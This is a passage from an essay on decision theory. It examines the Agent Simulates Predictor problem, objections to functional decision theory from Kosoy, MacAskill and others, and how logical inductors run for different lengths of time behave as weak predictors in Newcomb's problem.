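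A program's predictive power depends on whether the boundaries between its classes follow the agents' choices. Let *a* be the share of one-boxers who find the box full, and *b* the share of two-boxers who do. Then *a* − *b* measures how well the program separates the two groups. It is 1 for an infallible predictor and 0 for any constant predictor. For the parity program, it should be close to 0 in a large and varied population. Lewis's reliability is (1 + *a* − *b*)/2, so his threshold of 0.5005 corresponds to a separation of 0.001.

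This measure is problematic because it depends on the population. Suppose that 60% of one-boxers and 40% of two-boxers happen to have code of even length because of programming style. The parity program then has a separation of 0.2, two hundred times what an evidential reasoner needs to one-box. But an agent that counts its own characters learns what is in the box, and its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents, so it should two-box under both evidential and causal reasoning.

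We might ask whether the output depends on anything the agent controls. An agent can't change the length of its code by choosing one box or two, though its designer can by adding a space. The best design against the parity program is an agent that two-boxes and whose code has an even number of characters.

Even this test needs care, because an agent that chose differently would usually have different code. Suppose two versions of an agent differ only in the last line. If that line is `return ONE` in one version and `return TWO` in the other, the parity program gives the same output for both. If the lines are `return ONE` and `return BOTH`, the lengths differ by one character, so the output changes along with the choice. About half the time, it will change in the right direction. A real predictor's output has to change with the choice across many different ways of writing the agent.

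Whether a predictor passes this test also depends on what counts as control. A causal decision theorist would say that no earlier prediction depends on anything the agent now controls, so Newcomb's original predictor fails along with the one-line program. For Kosoy's learning agent, control includes only what the agent could discover by experiment. By this standard, the *k*-round predictor passes, because it fills the box after enough one-boxing. ASP's predictor fails because it reads the code and ignores the choices. It leaves the box empty every round, as `return DEFECT` would, so no experiment open to the agent can distinguish the two.

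This seems to me the best case for Kosoy's suspicion that predictors short of the limit may be absurd too, at least for an agent that has to learn. But the agent's designer can try out other programs and find one that gets the million.

### Fair problems

Kosoy complains that ASP isn't "fair", a word that *Functional Decision Theory* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2017) also uses to describe decision problems. The paper proposes that an agent should treat its choice as the output of a mathematical function, and ask what would follow if that function had a different output wherever anything computes it. If Newcomb's predictor computes the same function, the prediction changes with the choice, so the agent one-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory (FDT) appears superior to its rivals in every "fair" problem, meaning one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome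 depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem.

They need some restriction of this kind. A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) points out that for any decision theory, one can imagine a world where its followers are murdered and everybody else gets rich. We therefore learn little from a theory's failure in a world built to punish it.

A simple way to apply the condition is to check whether two agents that would make the same choices in a problem get the same payoff. They do with an infallible predictor, but they may not with the parity program, because one of two one-boxers may have an odd number of characters and the other an even number.

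The one-line program passes. Every one-boxer gets nothing and every two-boxer gets $1,000, regardless of how they reached their decision.

Kosoy is right that ASP isn't fair in this sense. For example, the predictor might search for proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length and face two programs that always one-box. One does so in a single line, and the other does so after a calculation so intricate that no proof within the limit shows how it ends. They make the same choice, but the single-line program gets $1,000,000 and the other gets nothing. Kosoy's own example, `return DEFECT`, is fair, so if it makes an unreasonable test, unfairness can't be the reason.

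One could defend ASP by counting computation as behaviour. Simulating the predictor before choosing would then be something the agent does, and perhaps the payoffs may depend on that too. But it's then hard to exclude a problem that pays only agents who choose by alphabetical order, since its payoffs also depend on how the agent computes its choice. I think the two problems differ because the predictor in ASP responds to an agent's reasoning only insofar as it makes the choice easier or harder to foresee, while the alphabetical problem rewards a method for its own sake. Still, this defence goes well beyond the original condition.

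Critics doubt that the condition is clear even for ordinary problems. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal, asks what it means for the outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behaviour. If it means evidential dependence, evidential decision theory will often do better than FDT. If it means something closer to causal dependence, a causal decision theorist will answer that Newcomb's problem itself isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't affect. Schwarz found no independent standard by which FDT always does best.

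William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, adds that claiming success in a class of problems that nobody has defined is a weak argument. Demski largely conceded this in his reply. He thought the paper could have used a setting where "fair" has a precise meaning, and suggested single-player game trees. Such a tree lists the player's possible moves, the chance events, what the player knows at each point and the payoffs. It can't represent an unfair problem, and it doesn't seem able to represent ASP either, because it doesn't record how long the player thinks.

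### When a predictor is too weak to care about

Demski accepted that some predictors are too weak to care about, and so in effect gave up step 2 of the argument. He was also willing to require that agents succeed only in versions of ASP where they can learn, rather than in the purely logical version. He still found it notable that one can build such similar problems in both settings, and he wanted to keep the analogy in mind.

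One natural way for an agent's designer to decide which predictors to care about is to compare the agent's payoff with the best payoff any program could get from the same predictor. In ASP, a program that always one-boxes gets $1,000,000, so the two-boxing agent falls $999,000 short. Against `return DEFECT`, no program can get more than $1,000, which is what the two-boxing agent gets.

By this standard, step 4 is false and the limit is harmless. The trouble comes just before the limit. Imagine a predictor that compares the agent's source code, character by character, with the single line `return ONE-BOX`. If they match exactly, it fills the box, and otherwise it leaves the box empty. It needs hardly any computing power. It is right about the program it recognises, and it is right about every agent that works out that its own box is empty and takes both. (It is wrong only about other one-boxers.)

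The best payoff against this predictor is $1,000,000, and only a program that can do nothing but one-box gets it. If falling short of the best program is a mistake, then any agent capable of thinking about the problem has made one. That conclusion is absurd, and reaching it here doesn't require taking a limit. The predictor's output isn't constant, and it never fills the box for a two-boxer. Kosoy's remark about predictors short of the limit seems stronger to me than her one-line example.

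ASP's predictor recognises far more programs than the exact-match predictor does. A designer might reasonably care about a predictor that recognises some generally capable agent, because that agent could get the million without becoming useless at everything else. This gives the designer a reason to take ASP seriously and ignore the exact-match predictor, although "generally capable" is imprecise.

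### Giving up as a commitment

Vladimir Nesov, replying to Kosoy under Finnveden's post, also leaned towards thinking ASP is unfair, but he thought it held a clue about *commitment races*. In these races, each party gains by committing before the others do, so it may commit before it knows enough.

Nesov asked what a predictor should do about an agent that can manipulate it. If the predictor starts scheming in return, it becomes just another agent. Perhaps it can only give up, which in ASP means leaving the box empty. Giving up then works as a commitment, which suits a predictor better than a general agent. Nesov's idea was that being a simple program is itself a commitment. A general agent is committed only to its preferences, and it would have to discard its knowledge to make a stronger commitment than the program's.

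Being the weaker predictor can have the effect of a commitment. Suppose two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. One player can simulate the other completely. The weaker player reasons that her opponent will foresee whatever she writes, so she writes 9. The stronger player foresees this, and the best reply is 1.

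The weaker player gets $9, much as the alternating automaton profited from an opponent that adapted to it. But a player that always chose 9, without any reasoning, would have done just as well. The weaker player's reasoning about her opponent helped her choose the number and had no further effect, much like the comment next to `return DEFECT`.

Nesov mentioned ASP's predictor and DefectBot together as things that make different commitments. ASP's predictor fills the box for one-boxers it can follow and leaves it empty for agents that two-box or that it can't follow. This gives designers a reason to build agents that are easy to predict. The one-line program always leaves the box empty, so it gives nobody a reason to do anything except take the $1,000. This can be called a commitment, but only in the sense that anything with fixed behavior is committed.

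### MacAskill's discontinuity argument

MacAskill starts with something too crude to be a predictor and gradually improves it, whereas Kosoy weakens a predictor until nothing of it remains.

MacAskill first observes that a predictor doesn't need to run anything like the agent's algorithm. For example, Scots might tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and the predictor might know only which the agent is. He thinks FDT would treat this as a mere statistical correlation and two-box. Since most practical ways of predicting people work this way, FDT would two-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory.

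MacAskill then describes a physical process, S, perhaps something like a brain lesion, that tends to cause both one-boxing and a full box. FDT recommends two-boxing, because S isn't predicting anything. Now suppose that S affects the box through another agent, who looks at S, sees that it will make somebody one-box, and puts the money in. FDT presumably now recommends one-boxing. We could then vary the case gradually, either by making this agent understand less and less of what it is doing, or by removing it and making S more complicated and agent-like until S is itself a predictor. At some point in either series, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation between one-boxing and two-boxing, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

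Replying about the nationality case, Demski was unsure that we want to one-box when the prediction method is so weak. Other commenters said that an English player has no hope of the million and might as well take both boxes. I agree with them if the player knows the method, because one-boxing doesn't change the player's nationality.

Demski also suggested that the dependence may be partial. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this is connected with how they choose. If one of them had chosen differently, perhaps the rest of that 10% would have too, and the statistics the predictor relies on would be slightly different. The change might be too small to alter the prediction.

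Demski replied that every theory of choice has discontinuities. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny change in the values can reverse the recommendation. A commenter, Vaniver, gave the example of a traveller choosing between two hotels. As the price of the more expensive one falls, the traveller at some point abruptly switches to it.

This reply works if the dependence between choice and prediction comes in degrees. Let *d* be the amount by which one-boxing raises the probability of a full box, according to whatever kind of dependence the theory recognises. One-boxing is then worth *d* × 1,000,000 − 1,000 more than two-boxing:

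| *d* | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.0005 | −$500 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.01 | $9,000 |
| 0.1 | $99,000 |
| 1 | $999,000 |

The recommendation switches abruptly at 0.001, but an agent at that point loses nothing by choosing either way. As with the hotels, how much the choice matters changes continuously.

The reply fails if dependence is all or nothing, so that a process either computes the agent's decision function or doesn't. A tiny physical change can then move *d* from 0 to 1 and the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $999,000, whereas hotel prices don't jump like this. An agent that is unsure whether a process computes its decision function can average over the two cases, which smooths out the jump, but this is less help to an agent that already knows every physical detail. Whether MacAskill's objection succeeds therefore depends on the correct account of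 dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares left as an open problem.

MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same thing if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, but different things if it means the same. One commenter replied that the calculators are plainly isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the outputs turns one into the other, and that this is all the theory needs.

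But if we look at only one decision, relabelling lets too many programs count as computing the same function as the agent. When the agent two-boxes, `return DEFECT` gives the matching output, so it computes the same function on that single input. To exclude it, we have to check what it would have returned for a different agent, or for the same agent in a different problem.

### Aaronson's suggestion that prediction needs a copy

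MacAskill's series assumes that predictors can be reliable at every level of sophistication. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that only the most sophisticated predictors are reliable. On his account, reliably predicting whether you'll take one box or two is "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it can predict everything else about you.

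Aaronson's reason is that you could base the choice on anything. In his example, a player remembers that Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville, caught him hiding candy bars. He counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee this, the predictor would have to know about the summer camp. Aaronson concludes that the predictor must run a simulation so detailed that it *is* a copy of you. You then can't tell whether you are the original or the copy. He argues that you should therefore one-box, because if you are the copy, your choice determines what goes in the box.

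If Aaronson is right, anything that reliably predicts you contains a copy of you, so the series has no difficult middle cases in which a predictor is reliable without containing a copy.

A reader named Wolfgang objected that the predictor needs to foresee only which box you pick, which might involve only a small part of your brain. He added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether you had read it and believed it. Aaronson answered that the predictor must be able to predict the choice and anything to which the choice might be sensitive. This requirement is much weaker than it sounds, because the choice of someone who always one-boxes, whatever he remembers about summer camp, is sensitive to almost nothing.

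How much a predictor needs to know depends partly on the agent. An agent that decides by counting letters in its childhood memories makes itself hard to predict, and will usually lose the million when it faces a weak predictor. Newcomb's problem also doesn't require near-perfect prediction, and a predictor can do slightly better than chance without a copy of the agent.

Aaronson's argument explains why an agent might treat a simulation differently from a crude predictor such as the line `return DEFECT`, the parity program, or a table of national averages, because the simulation is the only one of these that the agent might be. On his account, the reason for one-boxing disappears long before the predictor becomes a constant, although it's unclear how detailed a simulation has to be before the agent might be in it.

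### Is it only an argument from vagueness?

Step 2 of Kosoy's argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. If removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, then you can remove grains until only one is left and still have a heap. Likewise, if removing one step of computation never makes a predictor negligible, then the one-line program isn't negligible.

The puzzle also runs in reverse. An agent deciding whether to one-box can ignore the one-line program. If adding one step of computation never makes a negligible predictor important, then the agent can also ignore a perfect simulation of itself. This form of argument can be used to reach either conclusion, so it doesn't support one over the other. Whatever the right solution to the paradox of the heap, most people accept the clear cases at both ends and reject the claim that a small step never matters.

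If vagueness were the only problem, little would follow. Demski could say that full simulations matter, that `return DEFECT` doesn't, and that some predictors in between are borderline. ASP might still be a reasonable test of an agent if its predictor was clearly strong enough. A defender of FDT could likewise accept a blurred boundary between statistical regularities and predictions.

Accuracy is a number, and the agent's expected payoff is a function of it, so the payoffs determine exactly how accurate the predictor must be to matter to the agent's decision.

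Nobody in the exchange offered a similar number for the other kinds of weakness, and I doubt computing power could be one. When the agent's code is long, the parity program uses more computation than the exact-match predictor, because it has to count every character while the exact-match predictor can stop at the first difference. Yet only the exact-match predictor can reliably tell any one-boxer from a two-boxer. We need a scale that puts these programs in a sensible order before we can ask where on it a predictor becomes too weak.

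The exact-match predictor is also a clear case. We know what it does, and a thinking agent clearly shouldn't regret failing to match its one line. So part of Kosoy's objection holds even if we set aside the heap problem. Someone who wants agents to do well against weak predictors has to specify which ones, without simply picking those that give the desired answer. Kosoy mentioned logical inductors as one attempt to do this, but she wasn't convinced that good agents should be required to solve a problem with logic inserted "ad hoc".

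## A logical inductor run for less time than the agent

Suppose the agent and the predictor run the same reasoning program, but the predictor stops sooner. We can then measure how weak the predictor is by when it stops. Two runs of one program are easy to compare, although counting computing steps didn't put the parity program and the exact-match predictor in a sensible order. Demski built a version of Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) this way, using a logical inductor as the program.

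### Probabilities as prices

A program's output is a mathematical fact, but a predictor with too little time to compute it has to guess. Standard probability theory doesn't allow such guesses, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them. If an agent's code makes it one-box, "this agent one-boxes" follows from those axioms, so a reasoner who obeyed the theory would know the agent's choice in advance.

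*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with a weaker one. It treats a probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if a sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A *deductive process* lists theorems, and by stage *n* it has listed finitely many, for instance everything that Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves in at most *n* characters. A *market* gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1 at every stage. *Traders* are programs that see the prices and place orders, and an efficient trader computes its order for stage *n* in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

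A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. A loss or gain is possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth and falsehood that the theorems listed so far don't rule out. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents at every stage and a trader buys one share each time. Until the proof appears, the trader could lose everything it has spent. After that, every share is certain to pay $1, so the trader gains 50 cents per stage forever.

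The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

This has strong consequences, because any pattern that an efficient program can spot is a chance to make money. Suppose an efficient program can list infinitely many sentences, all of them theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the *n*th sentence at stage *n* approaches $1, even if the deductive process is far from proving it. Otherwise, a trader could repeatedly buy a share when a sentence on the list costs less than, say, 95 cents, wait for the proof and collect a dollar.

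### The algorithm and its cost

Garrabrant and colleagues also give a program that meets the criterion. At stage *n*, it does the following:

1. Take the first *n* programs from a list that includes every efficient trader.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scale down any order that could take a copy over its budget.
3. Add all the orders together, giving less weight to traders further down the list and to copies with larger budgets.
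4. Search for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2^(−*n*) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Such prices always exist because a trader, by definition, changes its orders only slightly when prices change slightly. If it would buy a sentence at a low price and sell it at a high one, there is a price in between at which it does neither. The combined trader's gains over all the stages then total at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

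The last step searches by brute force. To test a single list of prices, the program has to consider every combination of true and false for the traded sentences, which is more than a trillion cases for 40 sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, since it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and candidate prices. They describe their account of mathematical uncertainty as "ultimately impractical". A predictor that runs this program is therefore weak only compared with the agent.

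### A predictor that stops early

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski gives the agent time to run the inductor to stage *n*, but the predictor only enough to reach a much earlier stage, *g*(*n*). Suppose *g*(*n*) is log₂ *n*, rounded down. In problem 1,000,000, the agent runs the inductor to stage 1,000,000 and the predictor runs it to stage 19. The predictor looks up the inductor's price at that stage for "the agent one-boxes in problem 1,000,000". It might put the million in the box if the price is at least 95 cents, or put in an amount proportional to the price.

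Each *n* is a separate problem with its own boxes, and the agent cares only about the problem it is in. Demski needs the whole sequence because the theorems describe what happens as *n* grows.

With this choice of *g*, problems 1,024 to 2,047 all have a predictor that stops at stage 10. The number of problems that share a stage doubles with each stage, so a polynomial-time trader couldn't place orders on all of them. Demski therefore allows traders exponential time. He also assumes that the language has a compact notation for numbers, so that a sentence about problem 1,000,000 is only slightly longer than one about problem 10.

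If the agent one-boxes in every problem after some point, the sentences for those problems are all theorems, since a record of the agent's run proves each one. The predictor's price for them approaches $1. If the agent settles on two-boxing, the price approaches $0 by the same argument. The predictor doesn't need enough time to run the agent's program, because traders who bet on the pattern will keep winning. The argument applies only to an agent that settles on one choice.

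### An agent that decides by its final beliefs

One natural way for the agent to choose is *logical inductor decision theory*. The agent runs the inductor to stage *n*, calculates the expected payoff given each choice, and takes the choice with the higher expected payoff.

By stage *n*, the agent is well past stage *g*(*n*), so it can compute the predictor's price and work out what is in the box. It then two-boxes for the same reason as in the original ASP. The predictor's price for one-boxing falls towards zero, and the agent gets $1,000.

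Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that this can happen even if the predictor isn't weaker than the agent. In his example, the agent can take 5 or 10, and it gets a much larger reward if the predictor expects it to take 5. The predictor uses the same inductor at the same stage as the agent. Because the agent has access to the price, it still treats the prediction as a constant, so it nearly always takes 10 and misses the large reward.

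His agent occasionally tries each option at random, and it has a good reason to. Traders can make conditional bets, which are off if the condition turns out to be false. Take a simpler problem in which the agent just receives whichever amount it takes. A trader that starts with most of the market's money could bet that taking the 10 would turn out badly. The agent goes by the prices and takes the 5, so the bet is off and the trader keeps its money for the next problem. The agent could go on taking the 5 for ever. Random trials put a stop to this, because the trader loses money whenever the agent tries the 10. (Commenters noted that a different repair also works here, which is to make the prices respect everything that the deductive process has already proved.)

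In Newcomb's problem, however, random trials teach the agent to two-box. Suppose it one-boxes in 99% of problems and tries two-boxing in the other 1%, and the predictor can't tell which are which. The price of one-boxing is about 99 cents, so under the 95% rule the box is always full. The agent sees two-boxing earn $1,001,000 and one-boxing earn $1,000,000, so it switches. Once the price has fallen, the box is always empty, and the agent's rare trials of one-boxing earn nothing. A single unforeseen act doesn't change the prediction, which is also why Bell and colleagues' value-based learners went wrong.

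Without random trials, the agent might get the million by mistake. A rich trader could bet that two-boxing would earn nothing, which would lead the agent to one-box. The predictor would come to expect this, and the box would be full in every later problem. Because the agent would never two-box, it would never test the belief that led it to one-box.

### Filling the box at 95% confidence

If the agent one-boxes in every problem, it gets the million every time once the predictor's price reaches 95 cents. But it can do very slightly better under the 95% rule.

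The agent has enough time to compute some distant digits of π that the predictor's traders can't reach. Suppose that in each problem it looks at three such digits and two-boxes if they form a number from 000 to 048, which should happen in 4.9% of problems. If the predictor has no way of telling which problems these are, its price for one-boxing approaches 95.1 cents. The box is then always full, and the agent's average payoff is

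0.951 × 1,000,000 + 0.049 × 1,001,000 = $1,000,049.

As the share of one-boxing gets closer to 95% from above, the average approaches $1,000,050.

This relies on Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem about pseudorandom frequencies. They call a sequence of sentences *pseudorandom* with frequency *p* if the share of true sentences tends to *p* both in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that an efficient program could pick out given the market's prices. The theorem is that the price of the *n*th sentence at stage *n* then approaches *p*. Otherwise, traders could profit on average by selling shares if the price stayed above *p* or buying them if it stayed below.

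The agent gains at most $50 per problem by this method and risks losing the million. If it one-boxes in exactly 95% of problems, the price approaches 95 cents but may remain just below it, which leaves the box empty. The theorem gives no rate of convergence for the price, so the agent can't tell how close to 95% it can safely go. Making up for a single loss takes 20,000 problems at an extra $50 each.

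More computing power wouldn't let the agent gain more than this in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is *calibrated*, which means that among the sentences it prices at about 80 cents, for example, the share that are true must settle at 80% if it settles. So if the agent's share of one-boxing settles among the problems with a price of at least 95 cents, it must settle at 95% or more. The agent then two-boxes in at most 5% of these problems, where the box is full, so its average payoff in them is at most $1,000,050.

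The share may never converge. An agent that made its choices in longer and longer runs could stay ahead of the predictor for a long time, and the theorem would then guarantee only that the share keeps returning to the permitted range.

An agent that diagonalises does far worse. It one-boxes if the price of "the agent one-boxes" is below 95 cents and two-boxes otherwise, so that sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 95 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such a self-referential sentence approaches the threshold. It stays so close to 95 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. If the frequencies converge, the price is below 95 cents in about 95% of problems, and the agent takes an empty box. In the other 5%, it gets $1,001,000.

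| Agent, under the 95% rule | Share of problems in which it one-boxes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxes in an unpredictable 4.9% | 95.1% | $1,000,049 |
| Does the opposite of the prediction | about 95% | about $50,050 |
| Always two-boxes | 0% | $1,000 |

Two of these agents one-box about equally often, but one earns twenty times as much as the other. The diagonaliser two-boxes only when the box is full, as one would want, but its policy keeps the box empty in most problems.

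As Kosoy would expect, the predictor isn't reliably right about the diagonaliser. The diagonaliser can make each of its choices unpredictable, but it can't make the predictor's prices too high or too low on average.

### Filling the box in proportion to confidence

The extra $50 disappears if the amount in the box is proportional to the price. Suppose that the agent one-boxes in a share *q* of problems, in a pattern that the predictor can't anticipate. The price approaches *q* dollars, so the box holds *q* × $1,000,000 in every problem. The agent gets this amount whatever it does, plus $1,000 when it two-boxes:

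*q* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000.

Each percentage point of two-boxing adds $10 to the average and takes away $10,000, so it is best to one-box every time. The two rules compare as follows:

| Share of one-boxing | Box full at 95% confidence | Box filled in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 95.1% | $1,000,049 | $951,049 |
| 90% | $100 | $900,100 |
| 50% | $500 | $500,500 |
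| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that one-boxes 90% of the time does worse under the 95% rule than one that never one-boxes, because being that predictable earns nothing under the 95% rule, though it earns a lot under the other. Apart from this threshold, both rules give the agent the same reason to be predictable. The agent in the previous part missed the million because it chose after learning the price, and by then neither rule gave it any reason to one-box.

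### Being right the first time

A logical inductor could make the good opening guess that Demski wanted in his dispute with Kosoy about discounting. If it has the agent's source code, it can consider what similar code does in smaller versions of the problem, many of which it can run to the end. By the first real encounter, its probabilities have already adjusted to those results.

Generalising from small cases works only if they resemble the large one. An agent might one-box in every problem up to 999,999 and two-box from then on. A predictor that generalised from the earlier problems would fill the box in problem 1,000,000 and be wrong. A logical inductor would eventually correct the mistake, but not necessarily in time for the problem the agent cares about.

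The predictor can also see some of what the agent does early in its deliberation. Demski suggested that the agent could therefore commit to one-boxing early and keep refining its probabilities afterwards.

Kosoy asked how the agent would learn to rely on the opening guess, and Demski answered that it could practise. The agent is given a program that computes the payoff and includes the code of both the agent and the predictor. It spends the first part of its time on smaller, randomly drawn problems of the same kind, trying only to get the best score in each. The small predictor anticipates an early commitment to one-boxing and fills the box, but if the agent decides late, the box's contents no longer depend on what it does. After enough practice, the agent can learn that deciding early gets a higher score, without having played for real money.

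The agent in logical inductor decision theory also experiments, but with its final act, which the predictor can't foresee. The agent in Demski's version experiments with when to decide, and the practice predictors respond to that.

The agent has to finish this practice in time, and Demski accepted that if it discovers too late the value of deciding early, it can probably do no better than two-box. Kosoy thought the proposal sounded fairly reasonable and then modelled it in her own framework. The proposal meets her demand that the agent learn from repeated trials, though the trials are now computations the agent runs before the problem starts.

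### Does the stage measure weakness?

A good reason to specify a weak predictor as a logical inductor is that one short definition gives it calibration and many other useful properties, without anyone having to choose them one at a time. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from reasoning about mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and proved that ten others follow.

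The definition also helps with the conflict between computing power and axioms in the proof-based versions of ASP. Demski argues that logical induction combines these into a single scale, because an inductor with enough computing power learns to trust stronger proof systems.

If ZFC is consistent, an inductor that starts from PA provably comes to expect that no contradiction in ZFC has a proof shorter than *h*(*n*), for any computable function *h*. Suppose ZFC proves that an agent one-boxes, but the agent in fact two-boxes. The record of its run would be a ZFC proof that it two-boxes, and the two proofs together would give a contradiction. An inductor that expects no contradiction of that length should therefore expect the agent to one-box. It can do this without becoming certain that ZFC is consistent in general, which PA can't prove.

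However, these guarantees all concern what happens eventually, while the predictor stops at a particular stage. This is a serious limitation, because Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if two markets have the same prices at all but finitely many stages, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Roughly, this is because finitely many stages can change a trader's total gains by only a finite amount, and exploitation requires unlimited gains. They point out that one could set every price to zero at the 23rd stage and still have a logical inductor.

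One could also set every price to zero for the first million stages. Under the 95% rule, the box would then be empty for every agent, as with Kosoy's `return DEFECT`. If *g*(*n*) is log₂ *n*, the predictor would first use a later stage in problem 2^1,000,001, a number with 301,031 digits. So a logical inductor run to stage 1,000 can be the constant predictor that Kosoy thought made the whole notion absurd.

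Specifying a particular algorithm, such as Garrabrant and colleagues' own, with a fixed list of traders gives every stage definite prices, but the early ones may not be much better. At any stage, the algorithm gives a positive price only to the finitely many sentences that appear in some trader's order, so the price of one-boxing is zero for all but finitely many agents. The price of two-boxing is usually zero for those agents too, so the zeros reflect the absence of a prediction. FairBot(*k*) had a similar limitation, since it could recognise only finitely many cooperators at any budget. If the predictor stops before any trader has placed an order about any agent, its output is the same for every agent, and how soon that changes depends on the arbitrary sequence in which the traders are listed.

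There is also no general way to calculate how long to run the predictor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem, a stage after which the theorem's price stays within a given distance of $1. Such a function would let us decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible.

The computing power allowed to the traders might be a better measure of weakness than the stage. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit on traders, such as quadratic time, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. Changing finitely many prices doesn't affect this measure, because it concerns the whole sequence. Its limit is also absurd, because with no traders every market meets the criterion, including one that prices every sentence at zero forever. Short of that limit, though, we can meaningfully ask whether any permitted trader can profit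 from the agent's habit of one-boxing. If the agent always one-boxes, a trader needs to do little more than write down the sentence and keep track of its bets, but it may need much more time if the agent one-boxes in a complicated pattern.

As of 2026, researchers still lack a good practical approximation to a logical inductor. One idea is to count only traders with short programs, which would again weaken the inductor throughout the sequence. A short program couldn't contain the code of a complicated agent, so it could bet on that agent only as part of a more general pattern. That seems a reasonable way for a predictor to be weak, but the inductor's guarantee would still be about the long run, so an agent who faces a predictor at stage 19 couldn't use it to decide whether that predictor deserves any attention.

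### Whether logic belongs in the criteria

Beyond the choice of algorithm, Kosoy objected that the logic in this version of ASP was ad hoc. She asks what an intelligent agent should achieve before asking how it should work, and she usually answers with a *regret bound*, a limit on how much less the agent earns than the best policy it could have followed. She thinks there are natural models of how good forecasts help an agent earn more, but she knew of no comparable account for logic. If proving theorems helps an agent earn more, a regret bound will reflect that. If it doesn't, she sees no reason to include theorems in the standard for judging agents.

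Demski replied that he wanted to understand why a single encounter between agents who can read each other's code has so much in common with a repeated game, and wasn't starting from the observation that clever agents use logic. He couldn't state the relevant kind of regret without mentioning logic. He added that people manage to estimate how likely an unproved mathematical claim is to be true. Logical induction gives an account of what it means to do this well, although people don't do it by running Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm. He considered it an important but separate question whether logical induction also helps agents earn more reward.

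Kosoy had another way to study agents who read each other's code. She would pair members of a large population of learners for single games and show each the other's program, so that they could learn from experience how to reason about code. She also described a game in which running time alone gives the effect of repetition. Two players each submit a program, which receives the other player's program as input and must always have an answer ready. At every step there is a fixed chance that the run ends, and the programs' answers at that moment count as the players' moves.

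One program for this game starts with C, simulates its opponent, and switches to the opponent's answer once it knows it. Suppose the run has a 1% chance of ending at each step and the simulation takes 20 steps. An opponent that always answers D meets C only if the run ends within those 20 steps, which has a probability of about 18%. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, the opponent averages 1.36, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. Defection stays unprofitable as long as the simulation takes no more than 68 steps. The game therefore rewards cooperation in a single encounter, without either program having to prove theorems or assign probabilities to them.

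This is a good reply to one part of Demski's case, since it shows that a single game can resemble a repeated one without any logic in the definition. It doesn't cover a predictor that is too slow to simulate the agent and has to generalise from smaller cases. Kosoy thought learners could do this too. She imagined an agent attached to a computer. In its spare time, the agent could discover that a slow program and a fast one always give the same output, and then use the fast one when it needed a quick answer. She agreed that logical induction had moved her away from strict Bayesian methods and towards hypotheses that describe only part of the world, but she didn't think the logic was the important part.

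*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, addresses some of her complaint. It applies a similar idea to decisions instead of beliefs. The agent faces a long series of decision problems. A hypothesis recommends an option in each problem and promises a certain reward. Roughly, a rational agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis again and again, and follow those that keep their promises of high rewards. Such an agent learns to value a pseudorandom lottery at its average payoff, much as a logical inductor learns the frequency of a pseudorandom sequence. When agents of this kind play against each other, cooperation is one of the outcomes they can settle on.

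The standard here is the reward the agent actually receives, which is closer to what Kosoy wanted. But meeting this standard doesn't seem to get the agent the million from a weak predictor. Suppose the agent usually two-boxes and now tests the hypothesis that one-boxing earns $1,000,000. If the predictor doesn't foresee the test, the box is empty and the result counts against the hypothesis. If the predictor does foresee it, the box is full and the agent has a reason to follow the hypothesis again.

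## An early-stage logical inductor used by the agent to choose its own policy

An agent that decides by its final beliefs misses the million because it already knows the predictor's price when it chooses. In Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the agent instead runs a logical inductor, the price-setting algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, for a short time and uses its rough beliefs at that stage to pick a policy, which is a rule for turning later beliefs into an act. It then keeps running the inductor and acts as the policy directs. One possible policy is "take whichever option looks better at the end", and another is "one-box whatever you find out".

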